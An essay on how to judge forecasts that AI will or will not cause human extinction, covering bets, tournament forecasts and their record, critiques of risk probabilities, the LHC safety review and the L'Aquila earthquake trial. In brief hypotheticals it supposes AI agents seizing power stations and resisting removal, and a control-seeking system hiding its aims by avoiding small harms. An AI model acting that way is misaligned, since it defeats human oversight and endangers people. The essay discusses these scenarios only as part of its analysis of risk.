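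Later bets have had higher implied interest rates. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Vasco Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe Grilo or an organisation of his choice €20,000, adjusted for inflation, which is a return of about 21% a year. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid $250 to a Greg Colburn, apparently the same man, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Doubling his money in less than four years would give Caplan a return of at least 19% a year.

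These bets look like better evidence of what the borrower believes, at least if he could have got a bank loan, because people who can don't usually pay 20% above inflation. Colbourn wrote that he couldn't get one because he had no stable income, and that his main reason for betting was to signal how seriously he took the danger. He does seem to believe in that danger, since in the same discussion he gave humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. If everyone is still alive after that, the odds that he was right rather than a forecaster who said zero will have halved, which is far more than the same odds for Hubinger could fall.

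The borrower also might not pay. Someone who expects to die in three years has little reason to save for a repayment due in four years. Grilo calculated that the bet would be worthwhile if he received 60% of what Colbourn owed, and he expected to receive more. When others asked about securing such a bet against a house, Colbourn replied that he had heard from someone who had asked a lawyer that the contract would not be enforceable.

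An older bet comes closer to testing how dangerous superintelligence is. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates unaligned superintelligence and the world survives it. Yudkowsky doesn't lose this bet just because the technology arrives late, but the bet can also remain unsettled forever.

### Smaller harms

Harford mentions a more practical option, which is to check forecasts of smaller disasters. AIRO's AI models forecast disasters of several sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. He thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks by seeing whether the smaller disasters happen.

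Forecasters can build a track record on questions about smaller disasters within a few years, but it is hard to tell from that record how well they can forecast extinction. Skill at predicting how often a thousand people die would help in predicting how often a billion do if large disasters were just small ones that escalated. But banking crises or aircraft software failures might kill or ruin many people without providing much evidence about whether an AI system would try to take control, and a system that was seeking control might avoid causing any small disasters beforehand.

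Smaller harms can also change the larger risk. If an accident kills 5,000 people in 2028, governments may respond with strict controls that prevent a later catastrophe. A forecaster who expected both events would then be right about the accident and wrong about the catastrophe.

People who disagree about extinction may agree about smaller harms, and when they do, even a clear outcome can't show which group forecasts better. In 2022, superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than experts did, but LEAP's superforecasters gave a major harm event by 2050 a slightly higher chance than its experts did.

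### How people state very small probabilities

A person who writes "0.02%" may not hold that precise belief, because the answer can depend on how the question is asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment on the public, described earlier, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 2% to one in 30 million when researchers asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

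The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it's unclear which had more effect. Karger told Rodriguez that people often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant there was no chance, she said it was not zero, maybe 15%.

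Lower estimates are not necessarily more accurate. The 2022 tournament's superforecasters gave asteroids and similar natural causes a 0.0043% chance of ending humanity by 2100, and the experts' figure was almost the same. That is about 650 times as high as the public's second answer, one in 15 million, which was meant to cover every cause. The public's answer was far too low unless forecasters badly overestimate natural dangers, for which they had past events as evidence.

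Judging by the medians, AI's share of the total risk changed little, from 40% in the first format to 50% in the second, while the total fell by a factor of 750,000. People may be better at comparing dangers than at estimating how large each one is, but this is uncertain because several people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list.

Examples can help people estimate the chance of an event that resembles them. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her guess to one in 70,000. He said the true figure was around one in 50,000.

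Karger hopes to work up from questions like that to harder ones, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person 50 years from now. Researchers could at least learn which format gives the most accurate answers when they know the truth. Early results from a few hundred people suggested to him that the format matters. But the closer the questions get to AI extinction, the smaller the past record for checking answers, and there is no such record for AI extinction itself.

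### The record on AI progress

Forecasters do have a record on AI itself. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported how participants in the 2022 tournament had done on 38 questions with known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the progress that AI then made:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
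|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. By the same calculation as before, the olympiad result alone shifts the odds between the groups by $8.6/2.3$, or about 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. That is far more than humanity's survival to 2030 could shift them. If the four outcomes were independent, together they would shift the odds by about 65 to 1, but better language models raised all four scores, so the true figure is much lower.

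But the experts' success was limited to AI. They also expected more progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, where both groups forecast far too much. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the experts may have known more about AI, or they may have expected new technology to advance quickly and been lucky that AI did.

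Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither did better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. People who made more accurate short-run forecasts didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero.

The safer conclusion is that the test couldn't show whether the low estimates are as good as the high ones. A year earlier, Karger had expected muddled results because people who disagreed about the risks had given surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. He explained that a flat line and the early part of an exponential curve look much the same. Short-run questions will distinguish between the two views only once the curve has started to rise.

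A sharper test comes in 2030, when we can check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the odds in the experts' favor are multiplied by 9. If he hasn't, they are multiplied by 0.92, which slightly favors the superforecasters.

More recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions from several groups with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but their forecasts were fairly accurate if "six months" was read as six to 18 months.

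The misses were often large. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI wouldn't solve a great unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally confirmed the proof. Most forecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and METR's estimate reached that length in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

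Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and his critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He does include his own failures, such as giving AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by the end of 2027, and he may yet prove too optimistic about revenue.

He also reports that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. That exception matters here because extinction would be an effect on the world rather than a score on a mathematics test. Forecasters may underestimate how quickly AI improves on tests yet be roughly right about how quickly it changes everything else.

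### From AI progress to extinction

People who underestimated AI progress probably also put dangerous AI too late. How much this matters depends on the date.

The superforecasters' low estimate for 2030 depends heavily on their 1% chance of AGI by then. Raising that chance to 50% would make the estimate 50 times as high if the danger from AGI stayed the same. An error in the AGI forecast can make little difference for 2100, because they already gave AGI a 75% chance by then. Being certain of AGI by 2100 would raise their extinction estimate from 0.38% to only about 0.5%, and the AI experts' from 3% to 3.4%. The experts' estimate would still be almost seven times the superforecasters', so correcting both groups' timelines would leave most of their disagreement about extinction by 2100 unresolved.

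This adjustment is too small if earlier arrival makes AI more dangerous. A superintelligence built in 2030 rather than 2080 would have 70 years instead of 20 to cause extinction by 2100, and governments would have had 50 fewer years to prepare. The adjustment is too large if part of the danger comes from a sudden surprise and several years of rapid but harmless progress are reassuring.

If superforecasters were wrong about AI because they assume that the world changes slowly, the same assumption may also make them wrong about the danger. One observer has pointed out that some of the people with the best results in forecasting contests give higher risks than the average superforecaster, but the observer listed only three or four names, including the entire forecasting platform Metaculus.

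The argument has some force, but it doesn't justify any particular higher estimate. Expecting little change served forecasters well on most of the tournament's other questions. The sceptics in the institute's 2023 collaboration estimated a very low risk for this century even though they expected AI to surpass people at nearly all cognitive work. No benchmark has tested their other reasons for a low estimate.

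The record is a good reason to raise the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for 2030, which is probably their least reliable, but a much weaker reason to raise their estimate for 2100.

### Whether the numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of these figures. They argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, republished it in 2026 with a new preface. In the preface, they write that estimates of the risk are no more rigorous than they were two years earlier.

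Narayanan and Kapoor think there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is induction from similar past events, which they call a reference class. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of drivers of the same age in the same city, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it includes. Tetlock has argued that even apparently unique political events belong to such classes. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could look at other failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics, but they don't think anyone can use animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or industrial accidents to estimate how likely people are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

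Forecasters can also justify a probability by deducing it from a reliable model. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do so because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and he can predict the rest of the man's behaviour. Asteroids are an exception among extinction risks because physics gives astronomers a model for estimating the danger. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and society will develop.

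These forecasts can rest only on subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people tend to trust a number more than a verbal opinion, even if the number is only a guess. A figure such as 10% makes a vague fear look like the result of a method, even if the forecaster is sincere.

The problem is then legitimacy. If a government restricts the open release of AI models, it harms some companies and users, who are entitled to an explanation that reasonable people could accept, and "forecasters said 3%" is a weak one. Narayanan and his co-author don't object to using forecasts for research or private decisions, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel.

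A critic who works in forecasting replied that probabilities are useful even for unusual events, because they make people's beliefs specific and let others track who tends to be right about AI progress. That is true of AI progress, but it doesn't answer the objection about extinction, where the scores barely differ.

AI as Normal Technology claims that restrictive policies are likely to increase the risk. In a better reply, a reader named Aryeh Englander argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are likely to increase it. He agrees that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but wants the range to include high ones.

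Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a probability they don't state. They remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasion, and most people would agree that governments are right. Yet there is no reference class or tested model for alien invasions, so anyone who gives them a low priority is making a subjective judgement. A government that declines to regulate AI makes one too, and leaving out the number makes the judgement harder to argue with.

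The two authors' argument is stronger when a policy depends on the exact number. In a population of 8 billion, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.0001% for 2030 implies 8,000 expected deaths, while the AI experts' 0.02% implies 1.6 million. The higher figure might justify an expensive restriction that the lower one would not, and nothing that happens before 2030 is likely to show which is right.

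In that situation, Karger advises doing the calculation with both groups' forecasts. If the answer stays the same, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision, but if it changes, the decision-maker should be less confident. He suspects that people whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold would often support the same measures, such as liability rules for harm caused by AI. A reader of the writer Richard Hanania made a similar point about larger risks, arguing that 2% and 17% chances of extinction call for much the same response because either is intolerable.

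Carissa Véliz goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor and thinks that attention to such forecasts can do harm. She told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's wishes, and that frightened people may hand power to those who promise safety but don't deserve it. Yet she also writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the more pessimistic group she compares them with. That judgment is hard to justify if predictions are as uninformative as she claims. She may mean only that extreme numbers need more support than modest ones, which is sensible but is still a way of choosing between forecasts.

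Harford questions whether such forecasts are useful. He retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. Their total might have been exactly right and still not have helped, because they hadn't considered that people would want the power in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 3% would not know whether to spend its money on laboratory security, testing AI models or an agreement with China.

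## Reassurances that state no basis

Most people will hear somebody say that AI will not cause human extinction by 2030 rather than look up a tournament's forecast. The speaker will often give no number or argument, and the listener will have to decide how much to trust the statement.

### What "will not" commits a speaker to

Someone who says AI won't cause human extinction by a given date could mean that extinction is unlikely, as a friend does when saying it won't rain this afternoon. They could also mean that it's practically certain not to happen, as an engineer does when saying a bridge won't collapse. Or they could mean that it's impossible, as a mathematician does when saying nobody will find the largest prime number, because there isn't one.

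Listeners usually judge how certain a speaker is from the stakes. A friend's forecast for the afternoon can be wrong one time in five and still be useful, but nobody would hire an engineer if one in a hundred of their bridges collapsed. Extinction is far worse than a bridge collapse, so most people will take a flat statement that AI will not cause it to mean that the speaker is at least practically certain. The speaker may be much less certain than that, since someone who gives extinction by 2030 a 2% chance can truthfully say they don't expect it.

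Impossibility is the hardest of the three to defend. RAND's researchers started from a sceptical hypothesis and still couldn't rule out two of the three routes to extinction they examined. The prediction that AI won't be capable enough by 2030 may well be right, but it is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from any law of nature.

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against giving a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything except statements that are logically true or false, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650 and begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

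The reason for the rule is mathematical. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an event $X$ after some evidence $E$ comes in is

$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E)}$$

If $P(X)$ starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the evidence. Lindley's example was the idea that the Moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a chance of perhaps one in a million, because a person who gave it no chance could not change their mind even if many astronauts came back with samples.

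Suppose two people learn in 2028 that AI agents have seized a country's power stations and are resisting all attempts to remove them. Suppose also that such news is 1,000 times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction by 2030 as it is if AI isn't. Someone who started at one in a million should now say about one in 1,000, and a second, independent piece of news just as telling would bring them to roughly even odds. Someone who started at zero would still be at zero. In conversation the two people would have sounded the same. (In the 2022 tournament, the lowest superforecaster answer for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0, though that may be a rounded version of some tiny number.)

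People can still say "AI won't kill us all" in casual conversation, because the rule applies to the probability of extinction behind the words. It sets no minimum for that probability, so one in a trillion would comply.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what a reader should believe after an expert report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and experts make mistakes. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the argument is sound, with $\neg A$ for its opposite:

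$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

The first term is the report's figure multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails.

An argument might yield a risk of one in a million but have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%.

$$P(X) = 0.999 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000001 + 0.00001$$

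The possible flaw alone adds one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated risk of one in a million. If the argument instead concluded that the event is impossible, the total would fall only slightly, to one in 100,000.

The answer depends almost entirely on two inputs that nobody knows well:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is | Total risk, for a stated risk of one in a million |
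|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 20 | 1% | About 500 in a million |

For the first input, Ord and his co-authors looked at how often careful people get things wrong. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

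Many such slips don't affect a paper's conclusion, but some mistakes do. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test, Castle Bravo, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it from inside. These physicists had good theories, and the bomb's designers had every reason to be careful. Arguments about what AI will be able to do by 2030 are much looser, so one in 1,000 is too low an estimate of the chance that one is flawed. I would put it nearer to the last row of the table, at one in 20 or higher.

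The formula shouldn't be applied to every low number, though. A person's forecast can and should allow for the chance that it is wrong, which a calculation can't do. The superforecasters gave their own judgements, so if they had already allowed for error, multiplying their one in a million by ten would count their self-doubt twice. They may still have allowed for too little. If a forecaster sees a 1% chance of having badly misjudged AI, their forecast can be as low as one in a million only if they think extinction by 2030 would have at most a one in 10,000 chance in that case.

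### Does this inflate every risk?

If the stated risk is 40%, a hidden flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But if the stated risk is one in a million, there is almost no room below it, so correcting nearly any error would raise the estimate. For the same reason, correcting an error in an estimate close to 100% would usually lower it.

Some people objected that the three philosophers' argument proves too much. No one can show with certainty that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, so by the same reasoning perhaps we should never drop one. Ord and his co-authors reply that nobody can name a plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world. They add that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

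I think the reply works for pencils. With AI, people have proposed mechanisms, though others dispute them, so there is no reason for the risks of building it and of not building it to cancel exactly. But delaying advanced AI also carries a risk if it could prevent a pandemic, and if we allow for hidden flaws in the case for building AI, we have to allow for them in the case for waiting too.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper that compares AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, considers a similar objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The objection is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, anyone could forbid anything by claiming that it might cause an enormous disaster. The paper answers that this isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for Hubinger's 10%,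 but not for the superforecasters' one in a million for 2030, which is tiny.

The philosophers admit that their paper could be wrong. In their example, their method raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and the reported figure should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% leaves a risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

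The method shows that a stated risk of one in a billion is hard to believe, but it can't provide the right number. That would require knowing the risk if the argument fails, which is usually harder to estimate than anything in the original report.

### The collider

Physicists faced this problem in 2008, when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together at very high energies. Some people feared that it would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert everything it touched into strange matter.

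CERN's management commissioned a safety review from five physicists, four of whom worked at CERN. Their review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), found "no basis for any conceivable threat". But they also published their reasons, and an outsider can check the main one with a calculator.

Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have always hit the Earth, some of them with more energy than the LHC can produce. About $5 \times 10^{-14}$ of these energetic ones strike each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about $5 \times 10^{18}$ square centimetres, and it is about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old:

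$$5 \times 10^{-14} \times 5 \times 10^{18} \times 1.4 \times 10^{17} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{22}$$

About $10^{17}$ collisions were due to occur in each of the collider's two main detectors over its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore already produced the equivalent of the whole experiment about a hundred thousand times on Earth and about a billion times on the Sun, without destroying either.

Ellis and his colleagues point out a gap in this argument. Anything a cosmic ray creates would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas the collider's products could be slow enough to stay. They answer that the Earth would have stopped any black hole with an electric charge, that very dense stars would have stopped the neutral ones, and that both the Earth and those stars still exist. They also expect any such black hole to evaporate almost at once, although they acknowledge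 that nobody has directly observed the radiation that would cause this.

Ord and colleagues admired how these arguments support each other, since the danger is real only if all of them fail. But they didn't think the safety report should settle the question. One reason was the safety case for an earlier American collider, which put the risk from strangelets below two in a billion per year of operation. That argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3%, far larger than the stated risk.

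The argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. This was an error, because anyone alive to look will find that their planet has survived, however dangerous the laws of physics are. The American collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the error. When they corrected it, they found a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion held, but nobody knew during those five years that it would.

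Michelangelo Mangano, one of the LHC review's five physicists, later spoke at a conference in Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance that somebody had made a mistake was dozens of orders of magnitude larger, so the figure adds nothing to the argument from cosmic rays. It may even make the case look weaker than it is, because readers who rightly distrust the number could also distrust the reasons.

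### The earthquake

In the months before April 2009, small tremors kept shaking the area around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local amateur claimed to have evidence that a big earthquake was coming, and people were frightened. On 31 March a commission of experts met there to advise the government.

The scientists at the meeting were fairly careful. The physicist Claudio Eva said that nobody could rule out a large earthquake, because L'Aquila lies in a high-risk zone, according to Mother Jones' *Scientists Convicted of Not Predicting Earthquake* (2012). Franco Barberi, who summed up, said there was no reason to think a swarm of small tremors reliably predicts a major earthquake.

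The public heard something different from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, who said on television that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the tremors were releasing energy. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* explains that he recorded the interview a few hours before the experts met and that it aired afterwards. When a reporter asked whether people should relax with a glass of wine, he recommended a Montepulciano, which his lawyers later said was a joke.

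The earthquake struck on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Prosecutors argued that 29 of them had stayed at home because of the reassurance instead of going outside.

De Bernardinis did give a reason, which was that small tremors release energy and so make a large one less likely. Anyone could have learned by asking a seismologist that this was a bad reason. Most seismologists reject it, according to a Nature report quoted in Physics Today's *News organizations widely report scientists' dismay over Italian trial result*. The geologist Robert Yeats told Scientific American's *Faulty Justice* that science can't predict whether a swarm will include a damaging earthquake or simply die down. Sandman (2012), who criticizes how the experts communicated, thinks they share the blame because they let the public hear "no" when they had grounds for "probably not".

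In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad were appalled and took the verdict as a punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. On 10 November 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists. It acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13, and reduced his sentence to two years, which Mackinnon (2014) reported was suspended. A year later Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

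The only remaining conviction was therefore that of the official who had told people there was no danger. The appeals court hadn't yet published its reasoning when reporters tried to explain why it treated him differently, so their accounts don't establish that Italian law now punishes false reassurance. In a separate civil case, a judge in L'Aquila cut the damages for some of the people who died in one apartment block by 30%, ruling that they had been careless to sleep there after two tremors that night, according to 95047.it's *TERREMOTO L'AQUILA, SENTENZA SHOCK*.

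### Seven questions for a reassurance

The two cases suggest some questions to ask when somebody says that AI will not wipe us out. The order matters.

1. Which event is the speaker ruling out? "Extinction" leaves room for billions of deaths, or for a permanent loss of control.
2. By what date?
3. How sure is the speaker, preferably as a number?
4. What are the reasons, and can anyone else check them?
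5. What would change the speaker's mind?
6. How have the speaker's earlier forecasts about similar things turned out?
7. What does the speaker stand to gain or lose?

The event, the date and the number come first because you can't tell whether the reasons are good enough until you know what they are meant to support. A speaker's record and interests come last because they matter most when you can't judge the reasons directly. Four of the five LHC reviewers had an apparent conflict of interest because they worked for the laboratory that wanted to switch the machine on, but their evidence, the number of cosmic rays that hit the Earth, doesn't depend on who employs them.

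Hardly anyone covers all seven points in a television interview, so it's only fair to check what else the person has said or written before calling a reassurance baseless. For example, Marcus's headline in September contained no qualifications, but the essay under it gave a date and several reasons.

### Some recent statements

Carl Franzen, a journalist at VentureBeat, joined the argument on 21 September with *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), whose headline adds that readers shouldn't worry either. The event is clear enough, but he attaches no date or probability to his main claim. He does give two reasons for it. He believes an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be "intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence". He also argues that if it did turn on us, people would have many ways to fight back, including other AI systems of similar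 power on our side.

Franzen's first reason, if true, would hold for any date, so it is a much bigger claim than "not by 2030" and needs more support. It contradicts the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that a very intelligent system with almost any goal could find people in its way. It also covers only deliberate killing, although he says himself that the fear is of AI destroying people "purposely or accidentally". The second reason assumes that developers will have made at least some very powerful systems trustworthy, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether they can.

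He does better on the last two questions than most writers on this subject. He explains that he isn't an AI researcher, once worked in communications for a self-driving car company, and has been a fan of generative AI since 2022. He also admits that he was too optimistic about smartphones and social media. Because he discloses this, readers could reasonably discount his optimism a little.

Yann LeCun told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but he gave no probability for either. The meaning of his comparison depends on the event and the date. The superforecasters of 2022 also thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction by 2030 or a catastrophe by 2100, but they thought it was more likely to cause extinction by 2100. The quotation gives no reasons, but LeCun has argued in public for years that intelligence doesn't bring with it a desire to dominate,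 and anyone who wants to assess his view should start with that argument.

Jensen Huang has complained that Hinton's 10% figure rests on neither science nor research, and Hinton more or less conceded the point when he said that he wasn't predicting anything. The complaint is not a reassurance, though, because if 10% has no scientific basis, neither does zero. Huang's company sells the chips that AI runs on, which is a reason to look for independent support for his opinion, but not to think he is wrong about Hinton.

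Politicians' reassurances are harder to assess. Franzen writes that President Trump and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, have shrugged off the concern that AI is developing beyond human control. Someone could dismiss that concern without having any opinion on extinction. Franzen's summary also doesn't include the two politicians' reasons, so one would have to question them directly.

### The same test for a flat prediction of extinction

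AI as Normal Technology illustrates why a forecast needs a stated basis, with an example that could apply to either side. If its two writers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land in the next ten years, nobody would take the number seriously without first asking for the evidence.

The best-known flat prediction is the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes the event clear and includes the condition, but "it" is defined only inside the book, as superintelligence built with present methods. The title gives no date and expresses no uncertainty. The book argues for the claim at length, so the claim has a stated basis, whatever its other faults.

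It is less clear what could change the minds of people who hold this view. Survival until 2031 won't do it if nobody has built superintelligence by then. The decisive evidence against them would be people living alongside a superintelligence for a long time, which no one will ever see if they are right. They can still say what they would expect to observe before then, and readers should want them to. Yudkowsky underestimated AI in 2016, when he lost a bet that a Go program would fail. He and Soares also have a book to sell, and Soares runs an institute whose purpose depends on the danger being real. Like Coxon's shares, these interests are weak evidence about whether they are correct.

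The flawed-argument formula is a problem for anyone who is nearly certain of disaster. Take Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the argument behind it is flawed, and that the risk would be 20% if it were:

$$0.9 \times 0.9999 + 0.1 \times 0.2 \approx 0.92$$

The risk falls to 92%, which is still appalling, but the chance of survival rises from one in 10,000 to 8%. A 10% chance of a flaw seems low for an argument about a kind of machine that nobody has built.

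A false alarm often does less harm than a false reassurance, which is why we tolerate smoke alarms that go off when somebody makes toast. People who warn of a danger sometimes say that they should therefore be held to a lower standard. The difference in harm is a good reason to act on a fairly low probability, but it doesn't justify stating a higher probability than the evidence supports.

### True and justified

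If the tremors at L'Aquila had died down in April 2009, De Bernardinis's "no danger" would have seemed correct. It would have been just as badly founded, because he gave a mistaken reason and attributed it to scientists before they had met. Eva's statement that nobody could be certain was justified when he made it, whether or not an earthquake followed.

A disaster can also follow a well-founded forecast. A seismologist who told people in March 2009 that a large earthquake was possible but unlikely would have been reporting the science accurately, even though an earthquake killed 300 people a week later.

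If humanity is still here on 1 January 2031, everyone who said that AI would not kill us all by 2030 will have been right, whether they had good reasons or were guessing. Survival won't help us tell which, because it is nearly as likely under a forecast of a 4% chance of extinction as under a forecast of zero. We can examine their reasons now, but we will be tempted to skip this in 2031, once the forecasts have come true.

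### What a low forecast does not license

A low forecast that depends on certain precautions is not an argument against them. Doctors in a country where nearly every child gets the measles vaccine can safely forecast few measles deaths next year, but it would be foolish to cancel the vaccinations because of that forecast.

Forecasts about AI may work the same way. A reader of Hanania's newsletter suggested that some of the optimistic ones must allow for governments banning or restricting the technology. Another called it obviously invalid to argue that regulation is unnecessary because forecasters aren't very worried, since they may expect regulation to prevent the disaster.

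Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% if governments act and 2% if they don't, and gives them a 90% chance of acting:

$$0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.29\%$$

If a minister reads "0.29%" and decides that there is no need to act, the forecaster's estimate rises to 2%, almost seven times as high, because the lower figure assumed that governments would act. Nobody can say how far the published medians depend on such assumptions, because the organisers mostly didn't ask forecasters what they had assumed about governments. The obvious remedy is to ask for one estimate with new safeguards and one without, as the Delphi study did.

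A low probability can also come with a large expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030 gives 8,200 expected deaths, and the AI experts' estimate of one in 5,000 gives about 1.6 million. These figures are averages over a very small chance that everyone dies and a much larger chance that nobody does.

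Road crashes kill roughly 1.2 million people a year, so 8,200 deaths is about three days' toll. Someone who trusts the superforecasters' figure, and cares only about people alive now and the years to 2030, could reasonably put road safety first. The experts' figure is more than a year of road deaths. Neither figure includes the generations who would never be born, which Ord and colleagues think may be the greatest loss. They also leave out anything that happens after 2030, when both groups expected most of the danger to come.

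The expected loss also depends on how much one trusts the argument for a low risk. In the worked example, an argument that the risk is one in a million has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. This gives about 90,000 expected deaths, of which about 82,000 come from the chance that the argument is wrong.
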